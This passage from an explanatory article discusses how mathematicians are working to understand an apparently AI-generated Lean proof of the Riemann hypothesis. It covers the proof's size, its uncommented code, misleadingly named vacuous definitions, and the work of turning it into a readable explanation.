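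The two camps differ less over the evidence than in what they want to do next. Someone who wants to use the hypothesis needs only the statement, but someone who wants to prove the version for elliptic curves needs the method, and can't yet tell whether the chain of theta lifts is a widely useful idea or one clever trick in a proof that is otherwise routine. Claude may extend the proof to other L-functions before any human understands it. That would weaken the argument that people must understand a proof to build on it, though mathematicians would then have several certificates to explain instead of one.

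### Turning the code into an explanation

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that he intended "to write it properly". He plans talks as well as a paper, and his intuition is that the proof will be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Other researchers have started to turn the code into shorter explanations for specialists, but by December no journal had published a complete readable account. International Business Times cites early reviewers who think the core idea is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures, a family of results that includes Stepanov's theorem, to the whole numbers. Their description agrees with Alpöge's note but adds little to it.

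Lei and Ren's work on Navier–Stokes gives some idea of the effort. They needed about two months to explain part of the proof, even though they had a written paper to start from. People who want to explain the Riemann proof are starting from a four-page sketch that its author doesn't fully trust.

They also have to find the argument inside the code. A mathematician who spent one minute on each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas would need almost seven working years. The average theorem is only about 21 lines long, so many of them are probably small routine steps that an explanation can skip. The hard part is picking out the few hundred that make up the main argument, because the code has no comments.

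The names in the code may not be a reliable guide to its content. Number 10 mentions critics who found "vacuous" intermediate definitions, ones that nothing satisfies or that impose no condition. These can't undermine the final theorem, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernels accept its proof. They could easily mislead a reader, though, because a lemma with an impressive name may be trivially true.

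AI systems can help by trying thousands of shorter replacements for parts of the argument and keeping those that Lean accepts. Lean can't identify which version a number theorist would find illuminating, so specialists will have to read the candidates and choose. Tao said on the day of the announcement that digesting the proof would "take some time".
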